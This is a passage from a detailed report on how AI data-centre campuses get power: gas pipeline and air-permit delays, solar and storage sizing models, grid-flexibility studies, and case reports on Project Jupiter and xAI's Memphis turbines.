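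States have also held up pipelines through the Clean Water Act, which gives them up to a year to review a project's effects on water before a federal agency issues a permit. Some states got more time by asking companies to withdraw and resubmit their requests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned this in a final rule on 2 December 2026, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so it will not have helped any pipeline yet.

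### A 17-mile spur that missed its date

Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in southern New Mexico, is meant to run on fuel cells supplied with gas by a 17.77-mile pipeline spur. At the $10 million a mile that Boardwalk is paying for a large pipeline, the spur would cost about $180 million, or roughly 0.1% of the campus's stated value of up to $165 billion.

The pipeline company Energy Transfer applied to FERC in early 2026 to build the Project Jupiter pipeline. Part of the route crosses state trust land, and the state land commissioner refused permission in March (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). She refused again in July, citing the small revenue for the state and the environmental effects (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). In October, the state's attorney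 general called FERC's review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

The target date for gas has moved from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Even the later date looks optimistic, because much was still unsettled in October. Energy Transfer may still be able to build across the state's land, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a company with a FERC certificate can take state-owned land. It would first need the certificate, which opponents could also challenge.

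Oracle has considered bringing the gas by truck (Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). It already trucks gas to a site near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. At this scale, the number of deliveries is a bigger problem than the price. The whole campus would burn about 0.39 billion cubic feet a day at 55% efficiency. If a large trailer carries half a million cubic feet, that is nearly 800 loads a day, or about one every two minutes. Trucks could get the first building running, but the rest of the campus needs the pipeline.

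### Whether pipelines or gas wells would run short

The pipeline, rather than national gas production, nearly always limits the gas supply to a single campus. The United States produces more than 100 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and a 1 GW combined-cycle plant would use less than 0.2% of it.

People disagree about what would limit a large national expansion of gas supply. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said in October that infrastructure was the only thing holding back American gas. NCEA is confident that companies can build the pipelines if they get permits, but it expects wells to keep up only if gas prices are high. The chief executive of NextEra doubted that either drilling or pipelines would grow fast enough.

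NCEA expects data centres to add 10 billion cubic feet a day of gas demand by 2030, and export terminals already under construction to add another 15 billion. To meet both, production would have to rise by about 5 billion cubic feet a day each year for five years. It rose by about 4 billion a year between 2017 and 2024, from about 75 billion cubic feet a day to 103 billion, according to federal statistics. By this rough estimate, the industry would have to grow somewhat faster than it did during one of its best periods, which is difficult but possible.

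If production did fall short, AI companies would probably suffer less than other buyers. Even if the gas price doubled from $4 to $8 per million Btu, a 1 GW combined-cycle plant running at full output would spend only about $220 million more a year on fuel, which an AI company could easily pay. Households and chemical plants would cut back first, because developers could outbid them for gas, and the main risk would be to those other buyers' energy bills. Pipelines are a more serious risk to a developer's schedule than gas production, because a site without a pipeline can't get gas at any price.

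### Which gas plants need an air permit

Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme, a company must have a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026) gives the thresholds for a "major" source. In areas with clean air, the threshold is potential emissions of 100 tons a year of a pollutant for listed types of plant and 250 tons for others. The list includes large steam-electric plants, so a combined-cycle plant generally faces the 100-ton threshold and a simple-cycle plant the 250-ton one. In areas that already break air quality standards, the threshold is 100 tons or less. Smaller sources may need a simpler state permit.

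Nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, are usually the pollutant that matters most for gas plants. Regulators count what a plant could emit at full output all year, unless its permit limits its use. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) sets limits in parts per million of exhaust, each equal to about 0.0037 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million Btu of gas. Large turbines that run most of the year must stay below 5 parts per million, which requires a catalyst in the exhaust. A 1 GW combined-cycle plant at that limit could emit about 510 tons a year, five times the threshold. Aeroderivative turbines at 25 parts per million, the limit for temporary units, could emit about 4,000 tons a year per gigawatt, so 60 MW of them would reach 250 tons.

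A gigawatt of turbines will therefore almost always need a major permit. Some developers avoid this by accepting legally binding emissions caps just below the threshold. EPA considers this lawful, according to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025). One permit for the power company VoltaGrid in Texas allows 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where the threshold is 50. Harder (2026) reports in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* that environmental groups have threatened to sue, alleging that companies are dividing or limiting projects to avoid stricter review. If a court agreed, it could require a major permit after the plant was running.

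### How long the permit takes and what can start without it

Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) says that a major permit often takes a year or more. The applicant models how the pollution will spread and shows that its chosen controls are good enough, and then the public can comment. The Clean Air Act gives regulators a year to decide, starting when they consider the application complete.

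While waiting for an air permit, the developer can order equipment, clear the land and store machines on site. Since 1980 the rules have barred foundations, underground pipes and other permanent work for the polluting equipment during the wait. EPA said in a 1978 memo that it did not want a "white elephant" on its hands, and it worried that a permit would be hard to refuse once a company had a half-built plant.

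In September 2025, EPA loosened its limits on building before a permit arrives. Its new guidance lets a developer put up a building's foundations, steel frame and walls early, but not the generators, their foundations or their pipes, according to Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*. This helps the data centre more than the power plant. A rule that EPA proposed in May 2026 would also allow concrete pads and utility connections. It could save a gas plant several months of site work, though a developer who builds early "assumes the risk" of a refusal, according to Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026). EPA had planned to finish the rule by September 2026, but it was still a proposal when Harder wrote that month.

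A year of permitting does not delay a project whose turbine is due in 2031. Engines can arrive within 8 to 19 months of an order, so a project that uses them can easily end up waiting for its permit.

### Temporary generators

EPA's January 2026 turbine rule created a temporary category that can apply to bridging power, with less monitoring and paperwork for turbines that stay on site up to 24 months. A turbine that stays longer loses temporary status for its whole time on site, and the owner cannot restart the 24 months by replacing it with another temporary unit. The category is limited to turbines that burn up to 850 million Btu an hour. Aeroderivative turbines are well under that limit, but the older 90 MW design burns about 1,000 million and does not qualify.

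Two years covers less than half the wait for a campus that won't get a permanent turbine for five. The category also leaves New Source Review in place, so a developer can't use it to skip the construction permit. Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) explains that skipping the permit would take a separate rule treating portable turbines as "nonroad" engines, like those in construction machinery. Harder reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, claims EPA is preparing such a rule. Whether portable turbines count as nonroad engines is also part of a lawsuit over xAI's turbines near Memphis.

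### Other federal changes for gas plants

The January rule was weaker than EPA's 2024 proposal, which would have required catalysts on far more turbines (Sabin Center's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*). Leaving out catalysts saves money and means one less piece of equipment to order, but it raises emissions, which makes it harder to stay below the permit thresholds.

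In July, EPA (2026) said that its Acid Rain Program does not cover plants with no grid connection. The saving is modest because gas contains little sulphur, and a plant that later connects may lose the exemption. Developers who plan to run off-grid only until they can connect should allow for that. In September, EPA (2026) repealed a 2024 requirement for carbon capture on new gas turbines that run most of the time. This removes a large future cost for plants that sell to the grid.

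Another proposal, from July 2026, would let states decide whether to give notice and allow 30 days for comment before permitting smaller sources. It drew more than 4,200 comments and was not final by 6 October (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*). None of these changes shortens the main review of a gigawatt-scale plant by much.

### Land and approvals for solar

Solar farms don't need an air permit or a gas pipeline, but matching a 1 GW campus takes 14,000 acres, or about 22 square miles.

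On private land, the main approval usually comes from the county, through a zoning change or a special permit. This can take less than a year where officials are willing, but some local governments block projects. Ohio has let counties ban large solar farms since 2021, and researchers at Columbia University counted 459 counties and municipalities with severe restrictions on renewable energy in 2025. A project of 22 square miles may also cross a county line and need approval from both counties.

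Federal land in the western deserts offers large sites with a single owner, but approval has become less predictable. In July 2025 the Interior Department began sending dozens of routine solar and wind decisions to the Secretary's office for review. That October it dropped a joint environmental review of seven Nevada solar projects totalling 6.2 GW, leaving the developers to apply separately. A data centre developer with a deadline has good reason to prefer private land.

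### Solar tax credits and import rules

Under the July 2025 budget law, a solar farm can get the federal tax credit, typically worth 30% of its cost, only if it started construction by 4 July 2026 or is in operation by the end of 2027. Treasury guidance generally gives projects that met the construction deadline four more calendar years to finish, so one that started in early 2026 has until the end of 2030.

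A developer who starts now has about 13 months to qualify for the credit, which is too little time to build several gigawatts. The credit is worth about $1 billion on 2.8 GW of solar at $1.20 a watt. That is about 6% of the price of the chips in a 1 GW campus, so losing it would not rule out a project that was otherwise the fastest choice. The developer may also be able to buy a project that someone else started early enough to qualify. Such projects are likely to open around the same time, before 2031, and fewer may open after that.

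Battery projects that start by 2033 keep their credit. But both solar and battery projects begun after 2025 lose it if too much of their equipment comes from companies with ties to China or a few other countries. This affects batteries most because they rely on Chinese cells.

Tariffs can also slow solar projects. In 2025 the United States imposed new duties on solar cells and panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, some of them above 3,000%, and opened a case against India, Indonesia and Laos. If officials revise a rate, importers can owe more on panels that have already arrived, so some suppliers hold back until a case is settled. Buying panels before starting work on site removes most of this risk, and they are cheap enough to store.

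### Local opposition

In a Gallup poll from May 2026 that Harder cites, about 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and the resources the centres use. Troutman's report on off-grid data centres lists other complaints, including electricity bills, property values and tax breaks.

A campus that generates its own electricity puts less pressure on other customers' bills, but its neighbours have to live beside a power station. At a small off-grid data centre in Virginia, the gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026 and the site switched to diesel. Residents complained of burning lungs and 60-decibel noise, and a local official called for new laws on generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*.

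Developers and their trade group, the Data Center Coalition, reply that they can build quickly without dropping environmental safeguards. Some developers have signed a White House pledge to supply or buy all their own power and pay its full cost. The pledge addresses the complaint about bills but not those about noise or fumes.

Counts of affected projects are rough. According to Troutman, the research company 10a Labs reported in March 2025 that opposition had delayed $64 billion of American data centres. This total depends on what developers announced, and some projects may have had other problems. Heatmap, a news outlet that tracks local disputes, counted at least 25 data centres cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used 4.7 GW, or about 190 MW each on average, so most were much smaller than the largest AI campuses.

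Some places have stopped accepting applications. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents fought a proposed data centre. A moratorium does not usually affect projects that already have their approvals. A developer can also move to another county, but must then secure land, gas and permits again.

Court challenges can cause shorter delays than pipelines. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused Project Jupiter's air and well-water permits after environmental groups alleged a lack of due process (Brown, *New Mexico pressed pause*, 2026). In mid-September the court rejected two challenges and let the permitting resume (KSFR, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*, 2026). The pipeline, which needed the consent of only one state official, has delayed the campus for longer.

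## Computer models of campuses with little or no grid supply

A campus without a grid connection has to match supply and demand every hour of the year. No one had run a large AI campus mainly on its own solar panels when the first detailed studies came out in 2024 and 2025, so the case for the idea rests on computer models. Even *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025), which supports it, calls it "an unproven approach". Other models assume a grid connection and estimate how many hours a year the campus would have to run without grid power.

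### How the hourly models work

A typical model starts with a year of weather at one site, divided into 8,760 hours. It works out how much electricity the panels produce in each hour and subtracts what the campus needs. Any surplus charges the batteries, and once they are full the rest goes to waste. In a shortfall the batteries discharge, and backup generators cover whatever the batteries can't. From one hour to the next,

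energy stored = previous energy stored + energy charged × charging efficiency − energy delivered ÷ discharging efficiency.

The result can't fall below zero or exceed the batteries' capacity. At the end of the year, the model counts the hours when the campus had too little power.

The model then repeats the year with other mixes of equipment. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, in *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, tried panel capacities of 1 to 15 times the campus's load. They rejected any mix that missed the reliability target, which was 99% in their main case, and looked for the lowest levelised cost among the rest:

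levelised cost = lifetime costs ÷ lifetime electricity delivered, with both discounted to the present.

Many different mixes cost close to the minimum. Newkirk and colleagues found that designs whose panels and batteries differed in size by 5–10% cost within about 2% of each other, so a developer short of land can buy fewer panels and more batteries.

The choice of weather data matters more. Newkirk and colleagues used a "typical" year, which climate researchers assemble from decades of records, leaving out extremes. A design that reaches 99% in a typical year could do much worse in a bad one. Palys and Daoutidis (2026) instead used five years of real weather in *Optimizing Renewable Energy Storage Systems to Accelerate Sustainable Data Center Deployment*.

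### Sizing a solar campus for a constant 1 GW

Most of the models assume that demand hardly varies. A constant 1 GW load uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, 43% more than a 1 GW campus that averages 70% of its capacity.

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) gives solar panels in West Texas a capacity factor of 28.4%, so 1 GW of panels produces about 6.8 gigawatt-hours on an average day. Suppose that the panels can run the campus directly for 10 hours and the batteries have to run it for the other 14. Newkirk and colleagues assume that batteries return 90% of the electricity put into them. The panels then have to produce

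10 + (14 ÷ 0.9) = 25.6 gigawatt-hours a day,

which takes about 3.8 GW of panels. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues allow, they would cover about 16,000 acres. The batteries need to hold about 15 gigawatt-hours, or 3,000 containers.

S&P Global modelled a 627 MW campus and got a similar result, with 4.3 GW of solar panels and 14.4 gigawatt-hours of batteries for each gigawatt of load. It warns that this system would not keep the campus powered through several overcast days in a row, or when snow stays on the panels.

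Newkirk and colleagues show how much more equipment a reliable system needs. Their modelled design for a small campus in eastern Colorado uses 399 MW of panels and 1,188 megawatt-hours of batteries to reach 99%. The campus's average load is about 47 MW, based on their figures for servers and cooling. The table scales that design up to 1 GW and compares it with designs that use backup gas.

| Design for a constant 1 GW | Panels | Batteries | Land | Gas generators |
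|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% solar, 56% gas | 1.6 GW | few | 6,500 acres | 1 GW plus spares |
| 90% solar, 10% gas | 3.4 GW | 12 gigawatt-hours | 14,000 acres | 1 GW plus spares |
| Solar only, sized for an average day | 3.8 GW | 15 gigawatt-hours | 16,000 acres | none |
| Solar only, 99% of hours (Colorado) | 8.5 GW | 25 gigawatt-hours | 35,000 acres | none |

The first three rows are minimums based on average sunshine, and a real system would waste some of its output on bright days. Even so, using a little gas greatly reduces the solar equipment needed. Meeting demand in 99% of hours without gas takes more than twice as many panels as the 90% design, and still leaves the campus short of power for up to 88 hours a year.

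A developer who adds solar and batteries to a gas plant burns less fuel but has to buy almost as many turbines or engines. After a few cloudy days the batteries are empty, and the generators have to supply the full gigawatt.

### The December 2024 white paper

The white paper *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* popularised the idea of an off-grid solar campus. Its five authors came from the payments company Stripe and two energy firms, Paces and Scale Microgrids. According to pv magazine's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024), Stripe's staff conceived the project and helped with the modelling, Paces searched for land, and Scale Microgrids analysed the costs. The paper covers campuses that only train AI models, since these can be far from users and may tolerate more downtime.

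Their design combines solar panels, batteries and gas generators. According to pythonergy's *clean_ai*, a public cost calculator fetches the weather data, simulates the panels, simulates the flow of power between the parts, and then calculates the cash flows.

In the study, a system with 44% solar costs nearly the same as an off-grid gas turbine. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, the researchers' own summary in North American Clean Energy, says a system with 90% solar costs $23 more per megawatt-hour (MWh). For a constant 1 GW, that is about $200 million a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

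The 44% result is plausible because it is roughly the share that panels can supply in daylight without large batteries. S&P Global prices panels at $1,118 per kilowatt, so 1.6 GW would cost about $1.8 billion. Spread over 25 years at a 7% discount rate, that comes to about $40 per MWh of solar. An aeroderivative turbine burns about $40 of gas per MWh when gas costs $4 per million Btu, so the panels nearly pay for themselves in saved fuel. They would not beside a combined-cycle plant, which burns only about $25 of gas per MWh.

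Other models are less favourable to solar. S&P Global puts solar with batteries at $130 per MWh and a combined-cycle gas plant at $61, a gap three times as large as the white paper's. Its solar plant has no backup gas, so it needs more panels and batteries, and its gas plant is more efficient than a simple-cycle turbine. But S&P Global assumes the gas plant opens in 2028, and a developer who ordered a large turbine now could not meet that date.

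*The "Baseload" Solar Beatdown*, a post on the blog Energy Bad Boys, found that a half-gas, half-solar mix in Texas raised costs by a factor of 2.4. The blog's writers are critics of solar and offer cost modelling to data centre developers. An increase that large probably means the mix includes far more storage than daytime solar needs, or that the post compared it with a very cheap gas plant.

The white paper's search of the US Southwest found enough land for 1,200 GW of these campuses, all close enough to a gas pipeline for backup. The paper projected that AI training would need 15–150 GW by 2030. At 14,000 acres per gigawatt, 1,200 GW would cover about 26,000 square miles, slightly more than the area of West Virginia. The search tested only whether land was physically suitable. About 95% of the parcels are privately owned, and a developer would still have to persuade the owners and the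 county. Even so, the region has so much suitable land that a single developer could be refused many times and still find a site.

With diesel backup, a developer would not need a gas pipeline and could "build almost anywhere with good sun", according to the paper. But supplying 10% of a 1 GW load with diesel would take about 60 million gallons a year. The generators would run for the equivalent of 876 hours a year at full output, and even a few hours can be enough to require a major air permit.

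### Where the two-year estimate comes from

The white paper estimated that a large system could start running in about two years. It allowed one to two years for land and permits and another one to two years for construction, a total of two to four years, so two years is the best case unless the stages overlap. A later summary by the same team gives a shorter estimate of 12 to 18 months for a well-planned project with streamlined approvals.

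Newkirk and colleagues also use two years, a figure they took from the white paper and then checked with industry experts. One expert, a designer of solar systems, said large solar and battery projects take 18 months on average, with a range of 16 to 24. Another said the materials for a large battery order take about 12 months to arrive through existing suppliers, but building a new supply chain, for example after export restrictions, would take 18 to 36 months.

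These answers describe ordinary projects, but a gigawatt campus would need several times as many panels as any American solar farm has. According to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, smaller solar installations have the advantage of using low-voltage transformers, which are easier to get. A developer could therefore build many small blocks instead of one large plant. The backup generators would still have to arrive on time, which at present means choosing engines or used turbines.

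### Direct current, and the price of waiting

Solar panels, batteries and computer chips all use direct current, but most campuses distribute alternating current and convert it several times. Newkirk and colleagues compared direct-current and alternating-current solar microgrids (local power networks that can run without the public grid) with off-grid gas and with a grid connection. They modelled 4,378 points across the continental United States.

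Direct-current systems were 17% cheaper on average than alternating-current ones, a saving of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the abstract of *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*. This implies an average cost of about 41 cents per kilowatt-hour with alternating current, which is high because the average includes many cloudy places. At the sunniest sites, a direct-current system costs about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

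The design would be hard to build on one large site. Newkirk and colleagues assume distribution at 350 volts, at which delivering 1 GW takes nearly 3 million amps. A large campus would have to divide its supply into many separate blocks or use a higher voltage. The model also leaves out the special circuit breakers needed for direct current.

To account for construction time, Newkirk and colleagues added the value of idle chips to the cost of each power system, using a market rental price of $2.40 an hour for an H100. They assumed that solar takes two years to build and gas about four, including a three-year wait for a turbine. The table shows their results for a site in southeastern Colorado, in cents per kilowatt-hour.

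| Power system | Electricity only | With idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 18.5 | 62.9 |
| Solar and batteries, alternating current | 22.3 | 66.7 |
| Gas with diesel backup | 16.3 | 116.1 |

With idle chips included, direct-current solar was cheapest in 70–89% of locations, depending on how long a gas plant takes.

The model assumes that the developer buys all the chips on the first day and leaves them idle for years, but a real developer would order them later or use them elsewhere. Solar is still the better choice in Colorado without this assumption, as the study's figures imply that it is better there whenever an idle chip costs more than about 10 cents an hour. Solar's advantage is much weaker in cloudy places. On Washington's Olympic peninsula, its electricity costs $1.10 per kilowatt-hour before any allowance for how quickly it can be built.

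The choice of gas equipment matters more than the price of idle chips. Newkirk and colleagues consider 16 gas turbines and no reciprocating engines. If a gas plant took two years, as solar does, it would cost 58.5 cents in their model, slightly less than solar. A developer who can get engines in 8 to 19 months might meet that two-year schedule. For a developer who has to wait for a new large turbine, the model's three-year delivery assumption is too short, so it understates solar's advantage.

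The study prices land at about $600 an acre, so land has almost no effect on the estimated costs. That price is reasonable for desert, but it leaves out the difficulty of assembling tens of thousands of acres beside one campus. Cheaper batteries would also make little difference, since cutting their initial price by 20% lowers the cost of the direct-current system by 6%.

### Storing energy for months

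Batteries are a poor way to cover a dark winter, because a developer pays for capacity that sits full for most of the year. A campus could instead use surplus solar and wind power to split water into hydrogen, store the hydrogen, and turn it back into electricity when needed. This process loses more than half of the energy, but adding hydrogen storage costs much less than adding batteries.

Palys and Daoutidis modelled campuses in northern Virginia, Dallas and Las Vegas that used no fossil fuel. For a 50 MW campus in Virginia, storing energy as hydrogen as well as in batteries cut the levelised cost by 44%. Converting some of the hydrogen to ammonia, which is easier to store, cut it by a further 24%.

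Storage needs grow quickly with the size of the campus. A 500 MW campus in Virginia would need 21 gigawatt-hours of batteries if it used no other storage, seven times as much as the largest American battery facility. With hydrogen as the long-term store, it would need ten times as much hydrogen storage as the largest facility in the country. If it used ammonia instead, it would need 105,000 tonnes, enough to run the campus for about four weeks. That amount is within the normal range for the fertiliser industry, but neighbours might object to having so much of a toxic chemical stored nearby.

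Salt caverns can hold far more hydrogen than steel tanks. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) estimates that a 1 GW campus with a cavern would save $1.1 billion a year compared with one that had only batteries. That is about $126 per MWh, more than the price of electricity from many power plants, so the saving mainly reflects how expensive it is to get firm power from batteries alone. The developer would need a site with suitable salt underground.

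Curcio (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, finds that on-site hydrogen power would cost about 1.9 times as much as grid power, even after $1 trillion of global investment in equipment for making hydrogen. This is less favourable to hydrogen than the previous finding, but both can be true because a battery-only campus is a very expensive alternative to hydrogen.

Hydrogen would not help a developer build faster. In the larger systems that Palys and Daoutidis modelled, combined-cycle plants burn the stored fuel, so the developer would still have to wait for turbines and would also have to build a chemical plant. Fuel cells would avoid the need for turbines, but they are hard to get in the numbers needed.

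### Spare generators for an off-grid gas plant

Every machine in an off-grid gas plant has to stop for maintenance, and some break down. S&P Global estimates that breakdowns would make a single combined-cycle plant unavailable for 175 hours a year, and that planned maintenance would raise the total to 788 hours.

Spare units solve most of this. If each unit is available for a fraction *a* of the time and failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of *n* units are running is

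[*n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)] × *a*^*k* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *k*).

Newkirk and colleagues list availabilities of about 94% for a typical 50 MW aeroderivative turbine and 91% for a very large turbine. The table applies the formula to a 1 GW load.

| Generators | Total capacity | Share of time with at least 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units of 50 MW | 1.0 GW | 29% |
| 22 units of 50 MW | 1.1 GW | 86% |
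| 25 units of 50 MW | 1.25 GW | 99.7% |
| 2 units of 500 MW | 1.0 GW | 83% |
| 3 units of 500 MW | 1.5 GW | 98% |
| 4 units of 500 MW | 2.0 GW | 99.7% |

Small generators therefore need far less spare capacity. To be equally reliable, a plant with large units needs capacity equal to twice the campus's load, while one with small units needs only 25% more than the load. This saving partly offsets the fuel that small turbines waste. Scheduling maintenance carefully would improve all these figures, but a fault in the shared gas pipeline could stop every unit at once.

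Hot weather adds to the number of turbines needed, because turbines produce less power from warm, thin air. Newkirk and colleagues assume that an aeroderivative turbine loses 1% of its output for every degree Celsius above 15. At 40 degrees it loses a quarter of its output, so the campus needs 27 turbines instead of 20, not counting spares.

The gas design in that study also has enough diesel generators to run the whole campus, with at least 72 hours of fuel. A 1 GW campus would need about 5 million gallons, at a typical 70 gallons per MWh. The study assumes only 13.3 gallons per MWh, which contain less energy than the electricity they are meant to produce, so it understates the cost of diesel backup. Regulators typically limit backup generators to 200 to 500 hours a year, but the study does not apply these limits because it assumes an off-grid campus would get a full permit. A developer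 who relied on one large gas plant and covered all its stoppages with diesel could easily exceed those limits.

### Batteries for sudden swings in demand

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together to exchange results, so the campus's demand can drop and recover within seconds. *Comparative Analysis*, a textbook chapter, lists gas turbines among the generators that can follow changes in load without help, but very fast swings are harder for a small network to handle.

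The first thing to absorb a swing is the momentum of the spinning generators. They speed up when demand falls, which raises the frequency of the current. In the first moments,

change in frequency per second = (change in load × 60 hertz) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × generating capacity).

The inertia constant is the number of seconds a generator could supply its full output from momentum alone. The chapter gives 3.5 seconds for the public grid. If a 1.2 GW off-grid plant had the same constant and the campus's demand suddenly dropped by 300 MW, the frequency would rise by about 2 hertz in a second. Protective equipment could shut the plant down soon after. On a 150 GW grid, the same drop would change the frequency by less than 0.02 hertz in a second.

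Batteries can respond quickly enough to prevent this, and they don't need to store much energy. Absorbing 300 MW for 10 seconds takes less than 1 megawatt-hour of storage, though the electronics have to handle the full 300 MW. Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe storage at four levels: beside the chips, in the server racks, in the building's uninterruptible power supply, and in large batteries at the site. Developers can also program the chips to change their power use more gradually, which slows the computing somewhat.

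The hourly models can't test any of this, because a swing that lasts a second disappears in an hourly average. Newkirk and colleagues vary demand by only 8% from hour to hour and assume that the batteries or the uninterruptible power supply handle anything faster. Before ordering equipment, a developer would need a separate simulation of voltage and current over fractions of a second.

### Campuses that accept a few hours without the grid

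Most grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build for the few hours of highest demand. A campus that could stop drawing power in those hours might not need a new power plant.

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) at Duke University estimated how much new demand could fit in this way. They took hourly demand from 22 grid areas covering 95% of the country's peak load. They added the same new load to every hour and cut it back whenever the total exceeded the seasonal peak that planners had already prepared for. They then increased the new load until the cuts reached a set share of its annual consumption.

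| Share of annual consumption cut | New load that fits | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 2.5 hours |

A 0.25% cut equals 22 hours a year with no grid power. The actual cuts would cover more hours but usually be partial. In nearly 90% of the affected hours, the grid could still supply at least half of the new load.

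Even the smallest total is more than 50 GW, the level EPRI thought US AI capacity could exceed by 2030. However, Norris and colleagues left out transmission limits, so their model can't show whether the spare power could reach a particular campus. They also ignored how long power plants take to start up and change output. They say the country would still need new plants and lines.

The study attracted a lot of attention, and its lead author has since moved to an energy policy job at Google, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*. A follow-up that Duke published in February 2026 found that modest cuts in power use at peak times could substantially reduce the new generating capacity the country needs over the next decade, according to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026). That result concerns long-term savings, so it is little help in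 estimating how soon one campus could open.

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) models a 500 MW campus and the transmission lines around it at six real sites in one PJM utility's area, using the utility's own grid data. Four of the sites had transmission limits, and all six faced a regional shortage of generating capacity. At the constrained sites, the grid could supply the campus in more than 99% of hours, and the campus would need its own resources for 40 to 70 hours a year.

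The transmission shortages lasted between 4 and 16 hours, much longer than the average cut in the Duke study. Covering 100 MW for 16 hours would take 1.6 gigawatt-hours of batteries, or about 320 containers, so generators or a pause in computing may be cheaper. With enough warning, operators can save a training run's progress and stop it, but they would have to move the work of answering users' questions to another site.

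Brancucci and colleagues conclude that a flexible campus could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection. The time saved comes almost entirely from their assumptions of two years for the campus and a standard connection, and five to seven years for major grid upgrades. The model itself estimates how often the campus would have to do without the grid. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

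PJM's independent market monitor disputes the whole approach. In November 2025 it argued that campuses that promise to cut their demand but add no generation could cost other customers up to $5.48 billion a year in capacity payments, according to Bloomberg's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025).

Brancucci and colleagues avoid part of this objection because their campus also has to pay for new generating capacity to cover its guaranteed supply. They estimate that each gigawatt of new demand adds $764 million to the power system's costs, and that flexibility and the campus's own payments would cover about $733 million of it. But they assume that new capacity in PJM takes about five years to get through the queue and open. To start in two years, the campus would have to install its own resources or buy capacity from projects already well advanced, and there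 may not be enough of those projects for every campus that needs one.

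## Case reports: campuses that built their own power

Computer models can be used to size a plant, but measuring how long a developer takes to get one running requires real projects. Several American campuses have now opened with their own gas plants, and one very small campus runs on solar. Developers rarely publish the date when they decided to build or ordered generators, so most timelines have to start from an announcement, a land purchase or the first work on site. This makes the projects look faster than they were.

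### xAI's first campus in Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, has relied on temporary gas turbines more than any other developer. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced its first campus, Colossus 1, on 5 June 2024. xAI was converting an old factory, so it did not need a new building. By 12 June the site had at least 16 turbines with a capacity of 105 MW, according to Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from a Democratic congressman. xAI must have arranged these turbines earlier, perhaps during months of private talks with local officials, but the order date is not established.

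xAI's Colossus opened in July 2024 with an 8 MW grid connection, which the city's utility raised to 50 MW over the summer, but the first 100,000 chips needed about 155 MW, Tom's Hardware reports. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* says that the facility took 122 days to build and that xAI doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92.

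xAI had to pay for a new substation to get its first 150 MW from the grid. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the utility was still reviewing a request for a second 150 MW. The new substation was supplying the campus by about May 2025, 11 months after the announcement. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*, xAI then began removing turbines but kept about half of them for the newer chips until a second substation could open, which the chamber expected in autumn 2025. The actual opening date is not established.

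xAI ran the turbines for a year without an air permit. It applied for one in January 2025, covering 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35 on the site, and thermal images later that month showed more than 30 running, although the mayor had said that only 15 were. These dates come from SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. SELC, the Southern Environmental Law Center, represents the civil rights organisation NAACP against xAI, so its account is partisan, but the photographs and permit decisions are easy to check.

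After the NAACP threatened to sue in June 2025, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July. The effect on local air is uncertain. SELC cites a satellite study that found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived, but a change that small could have other causes.

### Colossus 2 and the Southaven power plant

xAI bought a site for a second Memphis campus, Colossus 2, in March 2025. In May the city's utility said that it had discussed up to 1.1 GW of grid power with xAI but had no final request. In July an xAI subsidiary bought a former power plant site in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi.

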